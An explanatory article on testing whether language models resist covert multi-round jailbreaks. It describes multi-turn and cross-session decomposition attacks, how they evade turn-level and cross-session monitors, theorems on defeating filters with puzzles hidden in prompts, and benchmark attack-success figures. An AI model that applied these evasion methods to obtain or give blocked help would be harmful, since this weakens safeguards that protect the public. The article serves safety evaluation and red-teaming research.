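# Verifying whether a language model can fully defend against covert multi-round jailbreaks

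## Jailbreaks spread over many messages

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers try to stop them from helping with, for example, biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. The best-known jailbreaks fit in one message, but a covert multi-round jailbreak spreads the harmful request over many messages, and sometimes over many separate conversations, so that each message looks like ordinary use.

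To verify that safeguards hold, a tester usually attacks the system and records what happens. This is fairly simple when the request fits in one message, because the tester only has to send it and read the reply. When the request is spread over many messages, the tester also has to know which parts of the system could have detected the attack, which depends on what text each part receives.

### What the model receives

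A language model normally keeps nothing from one message to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who connect their own software to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same arrangement. When a user sends a tenth message, the model therefore receives all ten of the user's messages and its own nine replies. A turn is one user message with its reply, and a session is one conversation.

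Within a session, the model has the information it needs to notice that a conversation is heading toward harm. It has no information from other sessions unless the product supplies it. OpenAI, for example, uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations.

Developers can also write the earlier assistant messages themselves, as Anthropic's guide explains. This lets a tester start from the middle of a prepared conversation. It also means that a submitted history doesn't prove what the model replied.

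### The safeguard layers and what each one sees

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model's refusals are based on the information it receives, which normally comes from the current session. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes one way to use information from outside the session. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses more of the cybersecurity requests that could serve either defence or attack.

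Input and output filters are systems separate from the model that read the user's messages or the model's replies and block those that violate policy. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies the reply's threat category and blocks high-risk replies. For some uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read the model's internal numerical state while it is writing. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a second check clears or blocks it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes steering a reply instead of stopping it, by adding instructions to the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) when a classifier suspects, for example, an attempt to produce spam.

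A monitor is any separate system that reads the traffic and flags or blocks suspected misuse, and filters are the simplest kind. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes three kinds of monitor by how much they read. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message and reply, a session-level monitor inspects the whole dialogue, and a cross-session monitor links several sessions and analyses them together. Researchers call a monitor stateful if it also weighs earlier messages or sessions.

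The large developers do run monitors with the widest scope. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the predecessor of GPT-6, mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has since widened the context its monitors use for high-risk users. Anthropic summarises interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, to catch activity such as automated influence operations that may break the rules only in aggregate. The companies' own descriptions show that such monitors exist, but not how much they catch.

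The outermost layer acts on accounts through warnings, restrictions, suspensions and bans. OpenAI escalates accounts that reach a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to human reviewers. This layer can draw on all the traffic that the company links to one identity, so it depends on linking that traffic correctly. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's requests through one account. OpenAI therefore lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

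### Three ways of asking for the same thing

In a harmless analogy, a robotics contest forbids outside design help, and a chat model must refuse to design a contest robot. Designing the robot stands in for the harmful task.

A student who asks the model to design the robot makes a single harmful request, which every layer that reads the message can recognise. The student might disguise the wording, which would make it a single-turn jailbreak, but the message must still contain the request.

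In a multi-turn attack, the student works within a single session. The student might first ask about the history of contest robots, then about how good entries usually work, and have a full design after a dozen turns. No early message reveals the goal. Li and colleagues found that the success of these attacks depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the harmful intent across turns than on matched increases in conversation length or the number of queries. A tester therefore cannot imitate a multi-turn attack by padding a blunt request with small talk or repeating it.

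In a decomposition attack, by contrast, the student asks in separate sessions which battery will run two small motors for an hour, how to reverse a motor, and how a light sensor tells a black line from a white floor. The student then puts the answers together at the workbench, and the model never designs a robot. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the attack as splitting a harmful goal *h* into sub-requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, although no single one of them does.

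That definition does not mention sessions, and the attacks in their benchmark place all the sub-requests in one conversation. Splitting a task into sub-requests and spreading an attack across sessions are separate choices. Doing both leaves the least for any one monitor to read, and "decomposition attack across sessions" refers to that combination.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case that closely follows the robot pattern. People seeking remote jobs under false identities used language models for help with each stage of recruitment, including cover letters and interview questions, and honest applicants ask for the same help.

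To measure how well the approach works, the same researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models could answer but would normally refuse, and that a weak model without safeguards got wrong. The simulated attacker used the weak model to split each question into innocent-looking parts, asked the strong model each part, and had the weak model combine the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually, raised this to 13.0%, and decomposition raised it to 45.3%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and Crescendo did better against it (86.0%) than decomposition did (79.3%). Decomposition helps attackers most against models that refuse well, so a high refusal rate does not prove that a model is safe.

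### Why the difference matters for testing

The later turns of a multi-turn attack usually become recognisably harmful. At some point the robot design appears in the transcript, where a judge can find it and a monitor can flag it. The tester mainly wants to know whether the safeguards react in time.

A decomposition attack may contain no message that is harmful on its own. Refusing a question about batteries, for example, would be a mistake, since nearly everyone who asks it has a harmless purpose. The tester therefore has to give the judge the combined result, which only the attacker has, and give the monitor several sessions at once, mixed with sessions from innocent people interested in batteries and motors.

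Brown and colleagues found signs of this difference in the internal activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Ordinary jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those for questions that safety-trained models refuse, while the pieces of decomposed tasks mostly produced activations close to those for questions that such models answer.

The sub-questions do not always look harmless. In the same study, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, so more than half of the attempted disguises failed at the first layer. *Magnet* (2026) compared three ways of delivering the same sub-tasks: all in one prompt, over several turns of a session, or over separate sessions. Among the attacks that failed, outright refusals were most frequent with one prompt and least frequent with separate sessions. Results vary a good deal between models, however, and for some, splitting the task made no meaningful difference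 to the attacker's success. A developer needs to test whether its own model is one of these.

### Basic measures

Five terms recur in almost every such test. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The person or model that decides whether an attack obtained harmful help | The judge rates a reply 8 out of 10, and the test counts 7 or more as a success |
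| Attack success rate | The share of attempts, or of harmful tasks, on which the attack succeeds under a stated budget and judge | 200 attempts on 20 tasks bring 12 successes, spread over 10 tasks: 6% by attempt, 50% by task |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker, human or automated, who changes approach in response to the defence | A fixed script succeeds on 2 tasks out of 100; an attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds on 30 |
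| Recall | The share of attacks that a monitor flags | The monitor flags 45 of 50 attacks: 90% |
| False positive rate | The share of innocent cases that a monitor flags | The monitor flags 20 of 2,000 innocent sessions: 1% |

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that jailbreak success depends on the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the defences in place. The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in its multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra, where the model passes for a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*.

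Recall should be reported with the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Pramod and colleagues therefore cap the false positive rate, at 10% in their benchmark, and report a monitor's recall under that cap. Real services would need a much lower cap. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, 100 of them attacks. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 innocent sessions. With a 10% false positive rate, it would flag almost 100,000 innocent sessions to catch the same 90 attacks.

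### How evaluation began

Early safety evaluations consisted mostly of single prompts. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests from 2024, gave researchers common standards for testing refusals. Starting with single prompts was reasonable because such tests are easy to run, and a model that complies with a blunt harmful request has plainly failed. Research on attacks also focused on single prompts, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that most of it still does.

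Work from 2024 onwards, including an experiment with human attackers, showed that defences built for single messages often fail over several turns. Researchers also published the first decomposition attacks on language models in 2024. Brown and colleagues then argued that tests built on direct requests do not capture real misuse. One of their examples is the person who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not directly how to build a bomb.

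Developers' own tests now include attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and with adaptive attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. Both evaluations left out the production safeguards, so their results reflect only the model's refusal training. In separate tests, OpenAI evaluated the model with its safeguards in place. The company's threat model for cybersecurity now includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

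A test that covers such users needs more than a list of prompts. Its parts, in the order in which a tester has to settle them, are:

1. the claim, meaning what the developer says the safeguards will prevent, and how far any test could prove it;
2. the harmful tasks, which must be hard enough that the attacker needs the model;
3. the simulated attacker, with its skills and its budget;
4. the judge, who may have to assess an answer assembled outside the model;
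5. the monitors that work within one conversation;
6. the monitors that link sessions and accounts;
7. the statistics, which turn a count of failures into a bound on the probability of failure;
8. the tests of live products, for which the US Government Accountability Office's undercover tests offer a precedent, and the assembly of all the results into one body of evidence.

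## What a claim of full defence says, and the limits on proving it

A claim that a model "fully defends" against covert multi-round jailbreaks can mean at least three things: that no attack works, that attacks rarely work, or that a successful attack takes a lot of effort or resources. These claims need different evidence, so a tester has to know which one the developer is making.

### Three versions of the claim

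In the table, an attack *a* is everything one attacker does to complete one harmful task, including sending every message in every session and combining the answers. *H*(*a*) equals 1 if the attacker gets harmful help and 0 if not.

| Claim | In words | In symbols | What would refute it | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | No attack in the set *S* obtains harmful help | *H*(*a*) = 0 for every *a* in *S* | One successful attack in *S* | A proof, or a test of every attack if *S* is small |
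| Low probability | An attack drawn at random from the distribution *D* rarely succeeds | Pr[*H*(*a*) = 1] ≤ *p* for *a* drawn from *D* | More successes in a random sample than *p* can plausibly explain | A large enough random sample from *D*, at a stated level of confidence |
| High effort | Every successful attack costs at least *B* | cost(*a*) ≥ *B* whenever *H*(*a*) = 1 | One successful attack that costs less than *B* | A proof that covers all cheaper attacks |

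One transcript of a successful attack refutes the no-failure claim, but proving it by testing would require trying every attack in the set. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a benchmark of 20 attack conversations, each five questions long, for a total of 100 questions. If any of them can appear at each of the five turns, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible sequences. Testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years.

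Even that would not prove the claim for real attackers, who can write questions that are not on the list. Models also normally choose words with some randomness, so a sequence that failed once might succeed on a second attempt. Wang and colleagues assume that in a large enough space, a tester can find a catastrophic conversation for any model. If they are right, the no-failure claim is false for every model and cannot be used to compare them.

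They therefore prefer the low-probability claim, which concerns the probability that at least one reply in a conversation of *n* turns reveals a harmful target when the questions come from a stated distribution. A single failure does not refute this claim. Suppose that all 10 billion sequences are equally likely and that the developer claims a failure probability of at most 0.1%. The claim would still be true if 10 million sequences produced harmful help, and an attacker would be looking for those sequences.

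The value of the claim therefore depends on the distribution behind it. Wang and colleagues define several, from questions picked at random to an adaptive procedure that tends to move closer to the harmful target when the model answers and further away when it refuses. The adaptive procedure is more like what an attacker does. But their judge flags a conversation only if a reply reveals the target, so a decomposition attack in which each reply is harmless on its own would count as safe.

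The high-effort claim matches how people often think about locks and safes, but tests can only set an upper limit on the effort needed to break the system. If a tester breaks it in 40 hours, we know that breaking it takes at most 40 hours. If ten testers fail in 40 hours each, an eleventh might still know a quicker way. Failed attempts make the claim more credible, particularly if the testers are skilled, but they do not prove it. A careful version also allows for luck by stating that an attacker who uses less than *B* succeeds with at most some small probability. It must also say what *B* measures, such as hours, money, questions or accounts.

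### Why each claim needs a condition on usefulness

A system that refuses every message satisfies all three claims. No attack on it succeeds, so its probability of failure is zero and no successful attack costs less than *B*. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this, in which a defence replaces every prompt with the same safe prompt. Every output is then safe, but users get the same response whatever they ask.

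Each claim therefore needs a second part about innocent users. One option is a cap *β* on refusals: Pr[the system refuses or blocks *u*] ≤ *β*, where *u* is drawn from a stated distribution of innocent requests.

The choice of innocent requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate innocent requests for the same information that an attacker needs from unrelated ordinary requests, and cap the share of each that may be blocked, at 1% and 0.5% respectively. With a single average, if one innocent request in a thousand concerned information that attackers also need, a provider could block all such requests and still report blocking only 0.1% of innocent traffic, even though students and researchers in that field would find the product useless.

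A testable claim might therefore be: "Skilled attackers with 20 accounts and 100 hours each obtain harmful help on at most 2% of tasks of this kind, and the system refuses at most 1% of innocent requests for the same information." This combines the low-probability and high-effort claims, and testers can challenge each number.

Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about the limits of defences. Each theorem depends on premises that not every safeguard meets, so these results do not prove that full defence is impossible, although some commentators treat them as proof.

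### Filtering text by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter can reliably block text based on its meaning rather than its wording.

Part of their argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Only some programs behave like malware, so no filter can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

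However, the theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited. The theorem also allows for a cautious filter that blocks every program it cannot confirm to be safe. Such a filter would let no malware through, but it would be less useful because it would also block some harmless programs.

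They then proved a result for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose a filter reads only the model's output, and permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some code would turn a forbidden text into it. The filter has no information about which codes the user knows, so it has to forbid the permitted text too. This applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

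This standard is so strict that a provider following it would have to block a soup recipe because, under some code, it could stand for a weapon design. The result also assumes that the filter reads only the output. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect the user's instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues state that their strict result does not cover filters that combine several sources of information. They also did not consider methods that use the model's internal state, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers.

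Their argument about "mosaic prompts", an early description of decomposition attacks, is more relevant to covert multi-round jailbreaks. If an attacker can request the pieces in separate sessions, a filter that checks each text separately cannot guarantee that the combination is permissible, however accurate the filter is.

But the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how to combine them. For example, a model can safely supply individual letters, even though every forbidden text is made of them, because someone who knows which letters to request already has the text. A decomposition attack is dangerous only if the pieces contain something the attacker lacks. Glukhov and colleagues therefore conclude that the practical risk has to be assessed case by case.

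They also describe a product for which a provider could, in principle, prove the no-failure claim. It would accept only pre-approved inputs and give only pre-approved replies, and the provider would check every combination in advance. This checking quickly becomes impractical, since 30 approved replies form about a billion combinations. The product would also be a large lookup table, without most of what makes a language model useful.

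### Small filters and large models

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would add delay and cost. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that the resulting difference in computation can be enough to defeat a filter.

Ball and colleagues studied input filters that run significantly faster than the model and have no access to its internals. A filter must also accept most innocent prompts, so it can't simply reject everything. They showed that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model, and some way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

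The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the best-known type, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, a product of two primes, at each step. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

In a toy example with *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is so large that nobody else can feasibly find its prime factors.

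In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. A specially constructed model finds the puzzle, spends the time needed to solve it and answers the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), the paper's first version, sets out the conditions in full. For a puzzle that takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some fixed *ε* between 0 and 1. It assumes that nobody can substantially speed up the repeated squaring without knowing the primes. Cryptographers have long relied on this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

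On innocent prompts, the model constructed in the theorem almost always behaves exactly like the ordinary model it is based on, so a tester who sampled prompts from the innocent source would almost never trigger the hidden behaviour. A system can therefore have a very low failure rate under one distribution of prompts and still fail every time for an attacker who knows what to send.

The theorem rules out a universal prompt filter, one that is much faster than the models it protects, needs no access to their internals and works for all of them. It does not show that filters fail for typical models. The researchers designed the model in the proof to solve hidden puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in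 2016. That is a good reason to treat the theorem as a warning, but it does not show how common such weaknesses are in language models.

The theorem also does not show that the model's own refusals must fail. In the proof, the specially constructed model answers a hidden request as the ordinary model would answer it in plain text, so it refuses any request the ordinary model would refuse. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone cannot provide safety, not that safety is impossible. They also conclude that effective filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals.

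Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than this. The article mentions the main premise, that the safety system uses fewer computational resources than the model, but then extends the conclusion to any filter-based system and any future technology. The main theorem does not cover a prompt filter as powerful as the model. The first version of Ball and colleagues' paper proved that even much stronger prompt filters can fail, but only for models built to cooperate with attackers, for example through a shared secret key.

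They also proved a theorem about filters that read the model's replies, and this theorem allows the filter to use more computing power than the model. It depends on the premise that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure that determines whether a reply is harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem as a security game and makes this premise explicit.

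The premise suits cases in which harm emerges only later. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The premise does not suit a reply whose danger an expert can recognise by reading it, and they note that output filters are trivial to build if harm is easy to determine. Extra computing power would not help an output filter against a decomposition attack, because the filter receives each answer without the others.

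### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt and colleagues proved that if such a defence is continuous, meaning that similar prompts produce similar rewrites, it cannot both leave safe prompts unchanged and make every output safe. A computer proof checker has verified the result.

For example, if prompts lie on a line with risk scores from 0 to 1, and only scores below 0.5 count as safe, the defence must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If the defence is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. The same argument applies at every turn of a conversation, even if the risk scores depend on earlier turns.

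The guaranteed failure may not matter much in practice, because it lies exactly on the threshold, and if the model's behaviour there is benign, it harms nobody. Bhatt and colleagues show that a larger region remains unsafe only if the risk also rises steeply enough near the threshold.

The theorem also does not apply to discontinuous defences. Such a defence could pass every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace all others with one fixed safe prompt, much as an ordinary blocking filter does. Nor does the theorem cover refusal training, output filters or human review, so it has little bearing on a product that combines these layers.

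### Limiting what an attacker can learn

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures how much an attacker learns from all the replies together, rather than checking whether any single reply is forbidden. It calls an attacker who combines replies in this way an inferential adversary.

Suppose the attacker wants the answer to a harmful question. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before the attack, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀). If the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still does not believe the correct answer.

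A defence meets their standard if the expected leakage is at most *ε* for every possible set of *k* questions and every attacker in a stated collection, whose members differ in their prior beliefs. This resembles a high-effort claim with effort measured in questions, because it limits what an attacker can expect to learn from *k* questions but not from an unlimited number.

If each reply leaks at most *ε*, then *k* replies leak at most *kε*, plus a term for any dependence between them. Even without that term, a provider that wants to limit the total leak over 20 replies to 0.1 has to limit each reply's leak to 0.005.

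Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism to enforce such a limit. It returns the model's real reply with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise. The value of *t* is the permitted leakage divided by the largest expected leakage from any single question, capped at 1. If the worst question would leak 0.5, a limit of 0.005 gives a *t* of 1%. Wherever the provider applied the mechanism, 99 out of 100 replies would be empty, including replies to innocent users.

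That mechanism is crude, and a better one might reduce usefulness less. But Glukhov and colleagues also proved an upper bound on usefulness for any mechanism that limits leakage per reply. Roughly, the bound is restrictive for innocent users who want the same knowledge as attackers, and looser for everyone else. It rules out having both strict protection and full usefulness when harmful and innocent purposes require the same knowledge, but it does not rule out useful protection against attackers who can ask only a few questions.

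Verifying the limit directly is difficult in practice because a tester would have to find the worst of all possible sets of *k* questions, which is the counting problem again. It is also difficult to hold each person to *k* questions, because the provider can only observe accounts. An attacker with 50 accounts that the provider cannot link can ask 50 times as many questions.

### Attackers with many identities

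Sun and colleagues analysed this situation for a defence that can see every request from every account, look up exactly what capability each answer would provide, and use unlimited computing power. It lacks only information about who will combine the answers. Three accounts might belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and if the requests are the same in both cases, the defence has to treat them the same way.

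In the robot contest from the earlier analogy, suppose the student needs one answer each about batteries, motors and sensors. Over the same period, innocent people ask 40 equivalent questions about batteries, 25 about motors and 10 about sensors. The provider only has to stop one of the student's three questions, so it would do best to block questions about sensors, which turns away the fewest innocent ones.

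If the student has one try per question and the provider cannot tell the student's questions from the others, the provider can at best lower the student's chance of success to 1 − *b*/*d*, where *b* is the expected number of innocent questions the provider blocks and *d* is the size of the smallest group, here 10. The provider halves the student's chance by blocking five innocent questions on average, and has to block all ten to reduce it to zero.

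The provider can do better if innocent users ask their questions from established accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. It loses this advantage if innocent users also use new accounts that look the same as the attackers' accounts.

Retries also raise the chance of success here, although every piece has to get through. Suppose the attacker's best request for each piece gets past the defence with probability *r*, and each attempt is independent. With *R* attempts per piece, the chance of obtaining all *m* pieces is (1 − (1 − *r*)^*R*)^*m*. For three pieces and an *r* of 20%, this is 0.8% with one attempt per piece and about 97% with twenty. As *R* grows, the chance approaches 100% unless the provider always blocks at least one necessary piece, which also means blocking innocent people who ask for the same thing.

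Another conditional theorem, from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), is that the better a model is trained, the closer its risk gets to the risk already latent in the data, whether that is high or low.

Sun and colleagues' pessimistic result holds only if every piece of the task can pass as innocent, the attacker can obtain identities that the provider cannot link, and retries cost little. A tester can check whether these conditions apply to a given product. For example, Brown and colleagues found with GPT-5 that the disguises do not always work. A provider can also change some of these conditions. Reliable identity checks would let it link an attacker's accounts, and a real cost for each new account would limit retries.

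## Choosing harmful tasks for the test

A test can end without a successful attack because its tasks were unsuitable. In the robot contest from the earlier analogy, if the model designs robots for anyone who asks, the student has no safeguard to get around. If the student could copy the design from a free manual, they gain nothing from a successful attack. And if no model can design the robot, the attack will fail however weak the safeguards are.

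Brown and colleagues therefore require three things of a task:

1. A strong model with safeguards refuses it when asked directly.
2. A weak model without safeguards cannot do it.
3. A strong model could do it if it were willing to.

The strong model stands for a developer's guarded product, and the weak model for one that the attacker can download and run without safeguards.

Older test sets tend to fail one of the first two criteria. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, fails the first because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. Splitting a WMDP question into parts also gave worse results than asking it directly, so a tester who used only WMDP might conclude that decomposition attacks don't work. HarmBench fails the second because most of the models Brown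 and colleagues tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks with a simple jailbreak template.

The first criterion also excludes some important tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that commercial models recognised some openly malicious tasks but largely missed those in which an ordinary-looking action served a harmful purpose. A developer still needs to test such tasks, but a plain request is enough to expose the failure.

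### Misuse uplift

Misuse uplift is how much more of a harmful task set an attacker completes with the strong model than with the weak one alone. For a task set *T*, Brown and colleagues define it as

Δ(*T*) = *r*_attack(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks completed by attacking the strong model, and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the attack completes 60% of the tasks and the weak model 25%, the uplift is 35 percentage points.

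The baseline is the weak model's score, not the strong model's score on direct requests. If the strong model refuses, an attacker can always use the weak model instead, so only the improvement over the weak model's score counts as help from the strong model.

The result depends on which weak model the attacker has, and it covers only the kind of help the tasks measure. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has a copy of the strong model could still benefit from the developer's faster hardware or better tools. A test that counts only correct answers would not measure this benefit.

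### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

Brown and colleagues generated many questions and filtered them to find tasks that meet all three criteria. They call this pipeline Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, or BSD.

| Step | What the researchers did | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful | 4,800 |
| Answerability | Kept questions on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer | 4,042 |
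| Refusal | Kept questions that Claude Sonnet (3.5/3.7) refused | 1,227 |
| Difficulty | Kept questions that the weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a higher starting number of 7,500 candidates across three rounds. Of these, 57 questions survived, and the researchers removed the seven most similar, leaving 50. The yield is about 1% on the first count and 0.7% on the second. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions, where uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

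The difficulty filter removed 96% of the questions that reached it. Someone guessing at random among four options would get at least four out of five attempts wrong on about 63% of questions, but only about 4% survived the filter, so the weak models must have been able to answer most of the questions it removed. Questions that a guarded model refuses were much easier to produce than questions that a weak model can't answer.

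To check that the final questions were difficult, Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse. They combined each model's scores on several sets of biology questions into one measure of ability, then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking by BSD score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94. The same comparison using scores on WMDP's biology questions gave only 0.11.

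This is good evidence that BSD scores reflect ability in biology, although ten models are a small sample. Rough 95% intervals for the correlation are 0.76 to 0.99 for BSD and −0.56 to 0.69 for WMDP. The correlation also can't show that every answer in the key is right, because strong models may score well partly by agreeing with the strong models that set the key.

### What the attacks gained

Each attack could call the strong model at most twelve times per question. In the most effective decomposition attack, the weak model was first trained on 700 harmless examples of how to split up questions. This training raised GPT-5's score to 50.6%, from 45.3% with the simpler version.

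The last two columns below compare that attack with two baselines. Brown and colleagues put the weak model's score near random guessing, so the uplift column subtracts 25%.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Decomposition attack | Gain over asking directly | Approximate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 49.3 points | 26 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 43.0 points | 21 points |
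| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% | 50.6 points | 41 points |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% | 37.5 points | 44 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% | 32.0 points | 49 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 17.3 points | 57 points |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | 3.5 points | 56 points |

The two baselines lead to nearly opposite rankings. Attacks on GPT-5 had one of the largest gains over asking directly, but GPT-5 gave attackers far less uplift than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions without any attack. A developer that reports only the gain over direct requests would make a model with weak refusals look safe.

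Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They are more useful for demonstrating the method.

With only fifty questions, each is worth two percentage points. A score near 50% could plausibly move by up to about 14 points in either direction with a different set of fifty from the same pipeline. That is enough to reverse the order of GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

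### Guessing and refusing

A refused question counts as wrong on a multiple-choice test, which is why GPT-5 scored 1.3%, far below the 25% that random guessing would give. An attacker who guessed after each refusal would score about 26%.

Guessing complicates comparisons between attacks. In a decomposition attack, the weak model always chooses a final answer, even if the strong model refused every part, while a jailbreak that is refused scores nothing. If all of Crescendo's failures against GPT-5 were refusals and the attacker had guessed each time, Crescendo would have scored about 35% instead of 13.0%. The simpler decomposition attack's lead would then shrink from 32 percentage points to about 10.

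A better baseline for decomposition is the same procedure without the strong model. Brown and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer the sub-questions itself, and it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the setup. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5's answers added about 17 to 23 points. That is still a substantial failure of the safeguards, but less than half of the 49-point gain over asking directly.

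A model can also pick the right answer from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, found that three models all did this on 405 WMDP biology questions, or 31.81% of the set. BSD questions are rewrites of WMDP questions, so they may have the same weakness.

The difficulty filter probably removed questions that the weak models could guess from the options, but a stronger model may be better at guessing. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal exam that was filtered until the filtering model scored only 20.4% with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on the same items. Testers can run this check on any multiple-choice set. Real attackers also don't start with four options that include the correct answer, so success on such a test may overstate what they could achieve.

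### Agreement in place of an answer key

Brown and colleagues used agreement among three strong models, rather than expert-written answers, as a proxy for correctness in the BSD answer key. This is convenient for questions that few people are qualified to answer, but the models can agree on a wrong answer.

One of the three was GPT-4.1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed how consistently GPT-4.1 answered GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of its 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement between models from three developers is stronger evidence than one model agreeing with itself, so the error rate in BSD is probably lower.

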